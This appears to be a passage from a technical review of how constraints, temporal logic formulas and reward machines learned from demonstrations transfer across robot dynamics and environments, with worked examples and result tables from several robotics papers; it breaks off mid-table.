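What happens when one robot uses a constraint learned from another? Qadri and colleagues answer by argument and did not run the transfers. They consider three robots that differ only in how strongly they can steer and brake, with tubes that nest inside one another:

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{BRT}_{\text{agile}} \subset \mathrm{BRT}_{\text{moderate}} \subset \mathrm{BRT}_{\text{sluggish}}.$$

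They conclude that only the first of the three cases below avoids over-conservatism. The third conclusion doesn't follow from their own assumption:

| Learned from | Used by | Qadri and colleagues conclude | What nesting implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile | Moderate or sluggish | No added conservatism | No added conservatism |
| Less agile | More agile | Over-conservative | Over-conservative |
| Moderate | Sluggish | Over-conservative | No added conservatism |

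Any way of driving that keeps the sluggish robot safe stays out of that robot's tube, because entering it would make failure certain. The moderate robot's tube lies inside the sluggish robot's, so safe driving avoids that tube too. The transferred constraint therefore rules out nothing that the sluggish robot could safely do.

Qadri and colleagues correctly point out that the sluggish robot must avoid every state from which it would be forced into the moderate robot's tube, and that these states include the sluggish robot's own tube. But by the argument above, the states it must avoid are exactly those in its own tube.

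The narrow passage example gives the same result. A moderate robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can safely travel at up to $\sqrt{2d}$ metres per second when it is $d$ metres from the rug. A sluggish robot that brakes half as hard can safely travel at only up to $\sqrt{d}$ metres per second. Its own limit is lower at every distance, so inheriting the moderate robot's limit would not slow it down. If the moderate robot inherited the sluggish robot's limit, it could drive at no more than 71 per cent of its maximum safe speed.

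So a constraint can move to a weaker body without loss but becomes too strict in a stronger one. Anwar and colleagues tested the easier direction when they transferred a constraint to the broken Ant. With two legs disabled, it can do only what the intact Ant could also do, so in theory its tube contains the intact Ant's. The Point may well be more agile than the Ant, but its constraint took only positions as input.

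The argument assumes that the robot plans with its own dynamics. Suppose the sluggish robot is 0.7 metres from the rug and moving at 1 metre per second. The moderate robot's constraint allows this state because the moderate robot could stop in half a metre, but the sluggish robot needs a full metre. A planner that simulates the sluggish robot's brakes would have slowed it down earlier, but a controller that only checks whether the current state is forbidden would let it drive onto the rug.

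Two robots may also have tubes that don't nest. One might brake harder while the other turns faster, so that each can escape some situations that the other can't. Each robot's constraint would then forbid some behaviour that is safe for the other. The target robot may also be unable to obey the transferred constraint, for example if it starts inside the forbidden set. Qadri and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, but name it as a further limit on transfer.

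### Using the dynamics to find the obstacle itself

If the demonstrator's dynamics are known, a learner can try to separate the constraint from the physical limits of the demonstrator's body. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method of this kind. The learner is given the system's dynamics, its control limits and the cost function that the demonstrator was trying to minimise.

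If a demonstration is optimal, any path that would have done better on the task objective must break the constraint somewhere. Zhang and colleagues later used the same kind of evidence. For each demonstration, the learner generates better paths that have the same start and goal and that the system could physically follow. It then divides the space into cells and searches for a set of forbidden cells that every generated path enters and no demonstration does.

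There are usually many consistent maps. To find the cells that are certainly forbidden, the learner assumes each cell in turn is safe and checks whether any consistent map remains. If none does, the cell must be forbidden. The true failure set is always one of the consistent maps, so, given a suitable grid, every cell this procedure marks as forbidden belongs to that set.

In a 5×5 grid, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible maps, and adding the more efficient paths reduced these to three. No further task could have distinguished the last three, because every more efficient path crossed both uncertain cells or neither.

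However, the guarantee applies only near the edge of the failure set. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that if the system moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ in one step, the learner can be certain only about states within $\Delta x$ of that edge. To be sure that a particular state is forbidden, the learner needs a path through it that does better than the demonstration on the task's objective and whose other states are all known to be safe. Such a path has only one state inside the failure set, so that state must be within one step of the edge. Chou and colleagues also show that the learner learns less when the dynamics are more restrictive, because there are fewer alternative paths to compare with the demonstration.

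The tube makes this worse when the constraint may depend on the full state rather than only on position. A robot that takes many steps to stop must pass through states in the tube, from which it can no longer stop in time, before it reaches the rug. No safe demonstration can show that those states are allowed. A rule that forbade only those states, and not the rug itself, would block the same paths, so the learner could not establish that any particular state is forbidden. If the rule is known to concern only positions, the problem largely disappears, since someone who walks slowly up to the edge of the rug shows that the positions along the way are safe.

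Chou and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of dynamics: a point that moves directly in any direction, a point with momentum, and a Dubins car. With a preference for smooth shapes, it recovered the obstacles with little or no error. They describe the method as generalising across dynamics, meaning that the same algorithm works for different systems. They learned each constraint from scratch and never transferred one between systems. They also recorded people steering a simulated car around a box. The error was the highest of all their tests, as they expected, because the drivers weren't optimal, so a path slightly better than theirs wasn't necessarily forbidden.

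In another test, a robot could slip on steep ground, so the demonstration avoided every slope of 0.05 or more. The learner received the slope as its only feature and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. A limit on slope should carry over to new hills much better than a list of forbidden coordinates. It may not carry over to new tyres, though, because the angle at which a robot slips, and therefore the failure set, depends partly on the robot.

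When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to estimate them too, and errors in the estimate can shift the learned constraint. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with a wall at $x = -3$. They specified in advance that the constraint was a limit on $x$, so the learner only had to find its value. From a single demonstration, their method placed the half-cheetah's wall at −2.98 but the Ant's at −2.05, which would have kept the Ant out of almost a full unit of safe ground. They link the error to the Ant's demonstration, which fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well. ICSDICE, an earlier method that had extra data, placed the half-cheetah's wall at −1.23 and the Ant's at −3.99, which would have let the Ant go almost a unit past the real wall.

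### A bound that is too loose to use

Yue and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for new dynamics in their Theorem 5.7, which adapts a matching theorem for rewards. It assumes that the true constraint stays the same and limits how much worse the learned cost function can make the agent's behaviour in the target. In the form that the proof reaches before a final simplification, the loss is at most

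$$\frac{1}{2\eta}\left(d_1 \sin\theta_{\max} + \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}}\,\right)^2.$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance between the learned and the true cost function, ignoring differences that can't affect behaviour in the target. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ measures how much the dynamics have changed, and is zero if they are the same. The error $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss that the learned cost function causes with the new reward but the old dynamics. The first term seems reasonable, since it implies that a small error in the cost function does little harm if the dynamics change only a little.

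The trouble is in the constant $\sigma$, which divides the error $\varepsilon_1$:

$$\sigma = \frac{\mu_{\min}\left(1-\frac{\tau}{2D}\right)e^{-2R/(\tau(1-\gamma))}}{D\,|S|\,|A|^{\,2+1/(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight of a bonus for randomness, $R$ is the largest reward, $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any permitted state.

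Yue and colleagues' own gridworlds have 49 cells, eight actions and a discount factor of 0.7. The exponent of $|A|$ is then $2 + 1/0.3 = 16/3$, and

$$|S|\,|A|^{16/3} = 49 \times 8^{16/3} = 49 \times 65{,}536 \approx 3.2 \text{ million}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the exponential adds a factor of nearly 800. Together with the 3.2 million, it multiplies $\varepsilon_1$ by about 2.5 billion, and the remaining factors, including those in $\eta$, increase this further. To guarantee a loss below 1, the error in the source would have to be less than one part in 2.5 billion. The constant $\mu_{\min}$ is also tiny in these grids, because it has to hold even for a policy that stays in the starting corner and reaches the far side only through a series of rare random moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 3.2 million would become a number with 94 digits.

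The bound therefore can't be used to decide whether a particular constraint will transfer, even in a small grid. In practice the learned cost functions did far better than the bound guarantees and worked in all four target gridworlds, although the change in dynamics there was mild. In the counterexample with a learned cost of 0.85, one unreliable move was enough to make a soft constraint fail, so some loss under new dynamics is real and not just a result of a loose proof.

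### Making a constraint less dependent on the body

One remedy is to choose features that don't depend on the dynamics, as Anwar and colleagues did for the Point and Chou and colleagues did with the slope. Qadri and colleagues point out that people who argue that rewards transfer usually assume such features too, whereas in their own experiment the constraint could depend on position and heading. Position alone would probably have been enough. Even next to the obstacle, the sluggish car can escape the wind if it faces away, so no position outside the obstacle makes a collision unavoidable. With enough demonstrations, a learner that saw only positions should therefore find the obstacle rather than the tube.

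However, the designer has to know in advance which features to leave out. A rule against passing people at high speed, for example, needs speed as a feature. But a learner given both speed and position can again confuse what the rule forbids with what was unsafe with the demonstrator's brakes.

Qadri and colleagues also propose collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each robot, and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, and it should be closer to the failure set than most of the tubes are. Villin and colleagues use a similar idea for rewards, and choose which dynamics to request demonstrations from so that they need fewer demonstrations.

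If the tubes are nested, though, their intersection is just the smallest one, so adding ten sluggish robots to one agile robot would in theory change nothing. The method helps more when the robots have different strengths, or when each covers a part of the space that the others missed. It is also sensitive to mistakes, since the intersection permits any state that even one learned constraint permits. If five constraints each miss 2 per cent of the truly forbidden states, and their errors are independent, the intersection misses nearly 10 per cent. Qadri and colleagues leave testing the idea to future work.

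Another approach is to keep the constraint as it is and make the policy more cautious about the dynamics. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) trains agents to satisfy constraints in environments that differ from the one they trained in, but an engineer supplies the constraints. For learned constraints, Yue and colleagues cite a method by Xu and Liu (2024) for finding a policy that stays safe across a predefined and limited range of dynamics. This could help a robot that has to brake on a floor of unknown slipperiness, but it can't correct a constraint that already includes a different robot's stopping distance.

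Yang and Sibai make deliberate use of the fact that constraint learning recovers the tube. They want a control barrier function, a function $B$ that is positive in safe states and keeps the system among them. It must satisfy the condition that in every state some action $u$ achieves

$$\dot B(x,u) + \kappa(B(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0) = 0$. The system may move towards danger while $B$ is large, but $B$ has to stop falling by the time it reaches zero. A safety filter then takes the action that an ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to meet the condition.

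Training such a function usually requires labels for safe and unsafe states, and the unsafe ones should include those from which failure is unavoidable. That is what an ideal constraint learner supplies. Yang and Sibai learn a constraint from demonstrations, use it to label simulated runs, and train the barrier function on the labels. They compare the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels:

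| System | Learned labels: collisions | Learned labels: successes | True labels: collisions | True labels: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point without momentum | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Dubins car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but not for the quadrotor. Training without a shortcut used for the table's results was slower, but it reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3 per cent. With two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations, the quadrotor crashed in about 66 and 75 per cent of runs.

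This method needs the system's dynamics and a controller that can already do the task. Yang and Sibai used the same dynamics for training and testing. The trained barrier function is specific to those dynamics, because whether some action satisfies its condition depends on how the system responds to its controls. The labels might be more reusable. An engineer could learn them from an agile vehicle, whose tube is close to the failure set, and then use them to train a new barrier function with a sluggish vehicle's dynamics.

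## Do learned temporal logic formulas carry over to new environments?

Learned cost functions transferred best when experimenters limited them to inputs that mean the same thing in every environment. A temporal logic formula has this limit built in. The kitchen formula (keep off the rug, scrape the plate before it goes in the sink, and eventually put it in the sink) refers to events rather than coordinates, so it stays the same if the owner moves the sink to another wall. Only the labelling function, which detects those events, has to account for the sink's new location.

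Formulas also combine without any weighing. Suppose the owner adds a rule that knives never go in the sink. If each formula $\varphi$ gives a run $\xi$ a 1 for success and a 0 for failure, then "and" takes the lower of the two values and "or" takes the higher:

$$(\varphi_A \wedge \varphi_B)(\xi) = \min\big(\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi)\big), \qquad (\varphi_A \vee \varphi_B)(\xi) = \max\big(\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi)\big).$$

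There is no such rule for combining two learned rewards. If one has values in the tens and the other in the hundredths, a robot that maximises their sum will mostly ignore the second.

The drawback is that two formulas may be impossible to satisfy together. If a rug fills the doorway to the pantry, no run can both stay off rugs and fetch the flour. Every run then scores 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer one failure to another, whereas a sum of rewards would at least produce a compromise.

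### Lava, water and a missing charger

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a small gridworld to argue for formulas. A robot must reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water, it must step on a brown drying tile before charging.

A version of the environment without water or drying tiles shows how a learned reward can fail. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, learns a reward from the demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, this reward leads the robot safely to a charger. But when the charger in the top left corner is removed and the reward is kept the same, the robot earns the most by walking through lava to another charger.

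For example, suppose reaching a charger gives a reward of 10 and stepping on lava gives a penalty of 4. One charger is four safe steps away, and another is three steps away with lava on the second step. The safe charger is worth $10 \times 0.69^4 \approx 2.3$ and the other $10 \times 0.69^3 - 4 \times 0.69^2 \approx 1.4$. If the safe charger disappears and the remaining safe route takes seven steps, that route is worth only 0.7, so the robot crosses the lava. The lava penalty was large enough for the source grid but too small for the new one, like the penalties that failed when the reward changed. A penalty of 6 would keep the robot off the lava in both grids.

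The formula "never touch lava, and at some point reach a charger" rules out the lava route in both environments. But Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote that formula by hand and gave it to the robot from the start, so the robot learned only the rule about water. The lava example therefore compares a learned reward with a hand-written formula, as Littman and colleagues' example did.

To learn the water rule, the method looks for a formula that the demonstrators satisfy much more often than chance. Let $\bar\varphi$ be the share of the $n$ demonstrations that satisfy a candidate, and $\tilde\varphi$ the probability that uniformly random actions would satisfy it. The candidate's score is

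$$n\left[\bar\varphi \ln\frac{\bar\varphi}{\tilde\varphi} + (1-\bar\varphi)\ln\frac{1-\bar\varphi}{1-\tilde\varphi}\right],$$

and the method discards any candidate that the demonstrators satisfy less often than random actions would. If all five demonstrations satisfy the candidate, the bracket reduces to $\ln(1/\tilde\varphi)$. A formula that random actions satisfy half the time then scores 3.5, and one that they satisfy 1 per cent of the time scores 23. A formula that is always true scores 0.

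This score favours strict rules. If two formulas fit the same demonstrations and one permits only a subset of what the other permits, the stricter one scores at least as high. With no limit on the candidates, the method could choose a formula that permits only the five demonstrated runs, just as a constraint learner can forbid every cell that nobody visited. The designers limited the candidates by supplying the four colours as propositions and a grammar that produced 930 formulas. The search begins with the strictest candidates and skips many of the looser ones that fit no more demonstrations. It computed $\tilde\varphi$ for only 172 candidates and found exactly the intended rule in about 95 seconds.

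Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude that the combined formula is robust to changes such as the missing charger. This follows logically if a permitted route to a charger remains, but they do not report running a robot in the changed grid.

### Setting a dinner table

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that returns a probability for each of many formulas. Each formula specifies conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the demonstrator must eventually complete, and the order of those subtasks. The designers supply the propositions and the labelling function, and the method infers which conditions, subtasks and orderings to include.

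It also favours strict formulas. A demonstration that satisfies a formula with $N$ clauses supports it in proportion to $2^N$, so adding a clause that the demonstration also satisfies doubles that support. If ten demonstrations happen to follow an unnecessary rule, they multiply the support for including it by 1,024. The prior probabilities offset some of this, and one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels the support from about four that satisfy it.

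The same group's Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extended the method to learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. They describe three tests:

- In a simulated navigation task, an agent visited points of interest and avoided threats. The threats moved to random positions for each demonstration, so the source itself contained many layouts. In a version with a partly fixed order of visits, the true formula was among the five most probable once there were 10 or more demonstrations.
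- In a physical test, six people set a dinner table a total of 71 times. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. One version of the method always ranked the true formula among its top five. Another added a rule that the fork comes before the spoon, which people had broken in only four of the 71 demonstrations.
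- In simulated air-combat exercises, the method learned from 18 exercises at a time to judge whether the pilots had achieved three objectives in six others. Its scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88. Recurrent neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, because they always predicted the most common outcome.

None of these tests used the learned formula to control an agent in a new environment. For the navigation and table tasks, Shah and colleagues compared the learned formula with the true one and reported more than 90 per cent similarity, measured as the number of clauses the two share divided by the number in either. This score is a weak guide to behaviour because it counts every clause equally. The true table formula has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order of each pair of dishes. Leaving out the centrepiece clause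 gives a score of 11/12, and adding one harmless ordering gives 12/13. Both round to 92 per cent, but only the first error would let a robot knock over the centrepiece. The air-combat test used unseen runs, but they came from the same kind of mission.

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) gives several ways for a robot to plan with a probability distribution over formulas. For formulas learned from demonstrations, it recommends adding each formula's probability to the robot's reward if the robot satisfies the formula, and subtracting it if the robot does not. Suppose the robot assigns a 30 per cent probability to a formula that requires dishes before cutlery, and 70 per cent to one that allows any order. Putting dishes first satisfies both formulas and earns a reward of 1. Putting cutlery first earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The robot therefore puts dishes first,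 which is sensible if that order has no drawbacks. Shah, Li and Shah used the approach on a physical robot, which set a dinner table after inferring the task from people's demonstrations. However, when two probable formulas conflict, the robot weighs one against the other much as it would with a scalar reward, though the weights are probabilities rather than arbitrary scales.

### The same task on different maps

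Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, learn both the structure of the formula, such as "mug before coffee machine", and the region of space where each proposition is true, such as where the coffee machine stands. The structure can carry over to a new building, but the regions usually can't.

Their learner assumes that the demonstrator tries to minimize a cost, such as path length, but may do so imperfectly. If a demonstration's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times the minimum, then any path whose cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ must violate the true formula. The learner proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations and uses a planner to search for a path that satisfies the formula with a cost below this limit. If the planner finds one, the formula is too permissive,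 so the learner records the path as a counterexample and tries again, allowing longer formulas when no short one works. It returns the shortest formula that explains the demonstrations, provided that the planner always finds such a path when one exists and the demonstrated movements are locally optimal.

Unlike the two scores above, this method favors permissive rules. It adds a clause only if the clause helps explain why the demonstrator didn't take a more efficient path, so it misses rules that didn't make the demonstrator's path less efficient.

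In the mug example, a point robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the learner found every part of the task except that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the optimal path on that map visited them in that order anyway. On a second map, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, and with both demonstrations the learner recovered the whole formula. Varied maps help here for the same reason that varied tasks help a constraint learner.

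Chou and colleagues then used the learned formula to plan a path on a third map, and the path completed the task. This does test the formula in a new environment, but with only one path, and they supplied the positions of the mug, coffee machine, goal and obstacles.

Their other tests kept the environment and changed only where the robot started or finished. A simulated seven-joint arm learned from two human demonstrations in virtual reality to press a faucet button, grasp a cup and deliver it upright. The learner recovered the correct order of steps and ignored a handover area that both demonstrations passed through by chance. A simulated quadrotor learned from four demonstrations to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. With only one demonstration, the learner confused the building with one of the regions to visit.

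Chou and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning may overfit to the training environment, but they don't test this claim. They compare their method only with another formula learner, on a toy problem.

### Searching for a formula and a policy together

Cho and colleagues make the most direct comparison with numerical methods. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL), takes the task reward as given and infers a formula that constrains how the robot may earn it. ILCL adapts the game that Kim and colleagues used for numerical constraints, so that one player chooses a formula and the other chooses a policy.

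The formula player uses a genetic algorithm. Its building blocks compare one state variable with a threshold, such as "distance to red is more than 0.2". Joining these with temporal operators gives 860 basic formulas for ten state variables. The algorithm starts from a sample of these formulas and some random variations. It then swaps parts between formulas, inserts, replaces or removes operators, and tunes the thresholds. A formula's score is the share of runs by earlier policies that it rejects, or zero if it rejects any demonstration. A penalty on length favours simple formulas.

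The policy player looks for the highest reward under the current formula. A formula applies to a whole run, so the policy must take into account how far the run has got. The method therefore translates the formula into a finite automaton and adds the automaton's state to the robot's. Whether the run broke the formula is also known only at the end, so the method gives each state and action the average cost of the recorded runs that contained it. The policy player can then use ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with a Lagrange multiplier. After several rounds, ILCL keeps the formula whose policy best matches the demonstrators' actions.

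Cho and colleagues tested four rules in three kinds of environment:

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Never enter red, and stay out of blue until reaching green | 20 | 10 larger maps with other numbers, sizes and positions of regions |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | As above |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact before the first | 100 | 4 wavy surfaces |
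| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg against the hole once it tilts far enough, and against the gripper's jaw until insertion | 100, with tilts up to 10° | 4 holes, tilted by 45° or 90° either way |

They trained a new policy in each new environment and recorded 100,000 runs for navigation and 20,000 for each of the other tasks. Three of the five baselines learn numerical constraints and come from Anwar and colleagues, Jang and colleagues (transferable constraint learning), and Kim and colleagues. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, are hierarchical methods that divide a task into stages. Option-GAIL extends the imitation method GAIL, and Hier-AIRL learns a reward.

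| | Seen environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| ILCL | Fewest violations on every task, at most 32.5% on Navigation 1; returns close to the demonstrators' | Fewest violations on every task, but 63.3% with the peg; high returns |
| Numerical constraint learners | More violations; two had high returns on wiping and the peg because they ignored the rule | Violations above 85.9% |
| Hierarchical methods | More violations, though Hier-AIRL had only 21% on wiping; lowest returns on most tasks | Violations above 85.9%, except Hier-AIRL on wiping, which often stayed at the start |

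The all-or-nothing scoring partly explains the 63.3 per cent result with the peg, because ILCL's violations there were small when measured by how far the runs departed from the rule. Cho and colleagues also attribute the result to the policy player, since a Lagrange multiplier lets a policy accept a few violations in exchange for more reward.

To separate errors in the formula from errors in the policy, they took one learned formula per task and checked whether 1,000 runs that satisfied it also obeyed the true rule. The runs broke the true rule 1.3 per cent of the time on Navigation 1, 18.5 per cent on Navigation 2, never on wiping, and 11.2 per cent on the peg task. Their returns were 69 to 97 per cent of the demonstrators'. For the peg task, at least, the learned formula seems much better than the policies trained to obey it.

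The formula for Navigation 2 has a loophole that helps explain why it did worst. It has the form "(something about green and blue) until red", and an "until" formula is satisfied as soon as its second part is true. An agent that starts in the red region therefore satisfies it without visiting green or blue. If no demonstration starts in red, the formula fits all the demonstrations, but the agent may well start there on a new map.

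Cho and colleagues also used a constraint learned in simulation on a physical Franka Panda arm. The arm inserted a peg into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90° while keeping it in stable contact with the hole. Training took four hours for each hole, within 10,000 steps of real interaction. They don't report the number of attempts, and they ran no baseline on the arm.

### How much of this is due to the logic?

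All the methods received the same inputs related to the constraint, and these inputs account for much of the transfer. In the navigation tasks, they include the distance to the nearest red, green and blue region, so "stay 0.2 away from red" means the same on every map. In the peg task, positions are measured relative to the hole, in a coordinate frame that turns with it. A hole tilted by 90 degrees therefore gives much the same inputs as a level one, apart from two that give the tilt.

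The numerical learners had these inputs too and still failed, so good inputs are not enough. But those learners lacked the memory that all four rules require. A numerical cost function could express the first navigation rule exactly if one extra bit recorded whether the robot had reached green. The cost would be 1 within 0.2 of red, or within 0.25 of blue while the bit is unset, and 0 otherwise. Cho and colleagues didn't give any constraint baseline such a bit, or a recurrent network that could learn one, so we can't tell from their results how much of the advantage comes from logic and how much from memory.

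The logic still helps, because the event that the bit records has to be chosen. ILCL inferred from 20 demonstrations that the relevant event was reaching green. An engineer who added the right bit by hand would be supplying the numerical learner with information that ILCL had to learn.

The hierarchical methods have a simple form of memory because they track which stage they are in, but they had to infer the task reward as well as the rule. Cho and colleagues gave them extra reward-related features to make this easier, whereas ILCL had the task reward itself in both the seen and the new environments. The low returns of the hierarchical methods may be due more to that difference than to any weakness of scalar rewards.

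Most of the baselines also did badly in the environments they learned in. A method that never learned the rule has nothing to transfer, so its failure on a new map is weak evidence about whether numerical constraints carry over. A better test would use a numerical learner that has memory and succeeds in the source environment, and compare how much each method's performance drops in a new one.

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses formulas written by the user to rank demonstrations and infer a reward. The method needed 3 demonstrations on a 5×5 grid and 5 on an 8×8 grid, while a standard inverse reinforcement learning method needed 70 and 800. But the inferred reward is tied to the cells of the grid, so a new map has to be the same size as the old one.

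In each of the tests above, the experimenters also made sure that the propositions could be evaluated. The gridworld robot had a colour sensor, motion capture tracked the plates, and printed markers on the gripper, peg and hole gave the Panda arm their positions. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would probably have none of these aids.

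## Do reward machines help an agent learn new tasks?

Cho and colleagues had to turn each learned formula into an automaton before they could train a policy for it. A reward machine is already an automaton, and it also lets the agent store what it learns about each step of a task separately. The agent can then reuse that knowledge in a new task that includes some of the same steps.

### Separate values for each machine state

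Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a version for reward machines, QRM, which keeps a separate function $Q^u$ for each machine state $u$. Suppose the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and the labelling function returns the propositions $\ell$. If these would take the machine from $u$ to $u'$ with reward $R(u,\ell)$, QRM moves $Q^u(s,a)$ towards

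$$R(u,\ell) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{u'}(s',a').$$

It does this for every machine state, not only the current one. A robot that passes the office without coffee therefore learns that arriving there with coffee would have earned a reward.

Here is a machine with three states for fetching coffee and delivering it, along with two variations:

| Machine state | Original task | New last step | New first step |
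|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: nothing fetched | *coffee* leads to $u_1$ | *coffee* leads to $u_1$ | *tea* leads to $u_1$ |
| $u_1$: drink fetched | *office* leads to $u_2$, reward 1 | *meeting room* leads to $u_2$, reward 1 | *office* leads to $u_2$, reward 1 |
| $u_2$: delivered | end | end | end |
| Old values still exact for | | $u_2$ only | $u_1$ and $u_2$ |

The last row follows from a theorem in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran et al., 2019). Two machine states are equivalent if every sequence of labels earns the same rewards from either one. In a given environment, equivalent states have the same optimal Q-function. The values for a machine state therefore depend on everything that remains to be done, not just on the next step.

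This is why a new last step also affects $u_0$, although the robot still has to fetch coffee first. Suppose the robot is in the middle of a corridor, with a coffee machine two cells away on either side. The office is three cells beyond the right-hand machine, and the meeting room is three cells beyond the left-hand one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery on move $n$ is worth $0.9^{n-1}$. If the coffee is for the office, using the right-hand machine leads to a delivery in five moves, worth 0.66, and using the left-hand one leads to a delivery in nine, worth 0.43. If the coffee is for the meeting room, these numbers swap. A robot that reuses its old values will still fetch coffee, but from the wrong machine, and then carry it to the office.

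When an agent stores its values in a table, a bad starting point slows learning but does not change the final result. Q-learning converges to the same optimal values from any start, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Q-learning with a neural network has no such guarantee, so starting from old values can make the final result worse.

An alternative is to train a separate policy for each step and reward it only for completing that step. A policy for "fetch coffee" could then be reused whatever comes next, but its reward wouldn't favor one coffee machine over the other. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) call such methods myopic in *DeepLTL*.

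*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) labels each state of a reward machine with a formula for the rest of the task. For example, once the agent has coffee, "fetch coffee, then reach the office" becomes "reach the office". The agent stores a Q-function for each formula and combines stored functions to get starting values for new tasks. If several equivalent formulas describe a new task, the agent chooses the one with the fewest parts it hasn't learned. In a simulated office and a Minecraft-like world, it learned new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch.

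Zheng and colleagues gave their agent the formula for every task. Most of the evidence on reward machines comes from studies like this, in which a person supplies the machine or formula and the policy transfers. In other studies, the agent learns the machine but uses it only on the same task. Testing whether learned specifications transfer requires an agent that learns a machine in one setting and reuses it in another, and few researchers have done this.

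### Planning with a machine that someone else wrote

At least eight methods published since 2021 transfer policies between tasks whose machines or formulas are given. Azran, Danesh and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer*, assume a function that generates the correct reward machine for every task. Their method, C-PREP, treats the machine as a small planning problem to find which transition should come next, then gives the agent that transition's label, such as "water boiled", as an extra input. It also adds $\gamma V(u') - V(u)$ to the reward for each step, where $V$ is the value of a machine state in the plan, so the agent gets credit for progress.

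They trained agents on one set of tasks in 6×6 grids, then continued training them on another set. The tasks were reaching a destination, visiting several places in any order, visiting them in a fixed order, and picking up and dropping off passengers. The results below show the share of the training on the new tasks that an agent needed to reach a given level of performance, averaged over levels, so lower is better.

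| Information given to the agent | Passengers, new locations | Passengers, new walls | Fixed order, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 97.4% | 86.3% | 98.0% |
| Description and progress rewards | 95.2% | 54.2% | 95.2% |
| Description, progress rewards and current labels | 37.6% | 37.5% | 97.5% |
| Description, progress rewards and planned next label (C-PREP) | 21.7% | 29.0% | 32.9% |

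The third agent is a strong baseline because it had the same propositions and progress rewards as C-PREP and lacked only the planned next step. For the passenger tasks, much of the improvement over the plain description came before planning was added. The gap between the last two rows is uncertain because there were only five runs, and with new walls the standard deviations were about 25 points for both agents. For the simplest task, reaching one destination, the third agent was slightly faster than C-PREP.

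Planning clearly helped when the order of visits changed. Only agents with C-PREP got beyond a low level of performance on these tasks, so planning did more than speed up learning. The task description already contained the new order, but the other agents did not learn to use it. C-PREP did even better without the description, at 22.5 per cent. In the other tasks, removing the description made C-PREP perform much worse, because the reward machines were too coarse to tell most of the tasks apart.

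Azran and colleagues also compared each transferred agent with one trained from scratch on the new tasks. C-PREP with the task description was the only version that benefited from transfer in all seven comparisons. Agents given only the description usually did worse than agents trained from scratch. In a further experiment, where the description identified the task without explaining it, training from scratch was better than transfer in 60 per cent of runs.

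### One policy for any formula

Newer methods train a single policy that accepts a formula as input, so that it can attempt a new task without further training. DeepLTL translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which can also represent tasks that never end, such as patrolling. It finds the paths through the automaton that would satisfy the formula and writes each as a sequence of pairs, where each pair gives the labels to reach next and the labels to avoid until then. The policy trains on random sequences and receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting a label it should avoid. When given a new formula, the agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value.

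Since that estimate covers the whole sequence, the agent can choose the coffee machine on the way to the meeting room. Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with two earlier methods on 16 complicated formulas, after 15 million training steps in each environment. The average success rates were:

| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters on a 7×7 grid | 62% | 94% | 99% |
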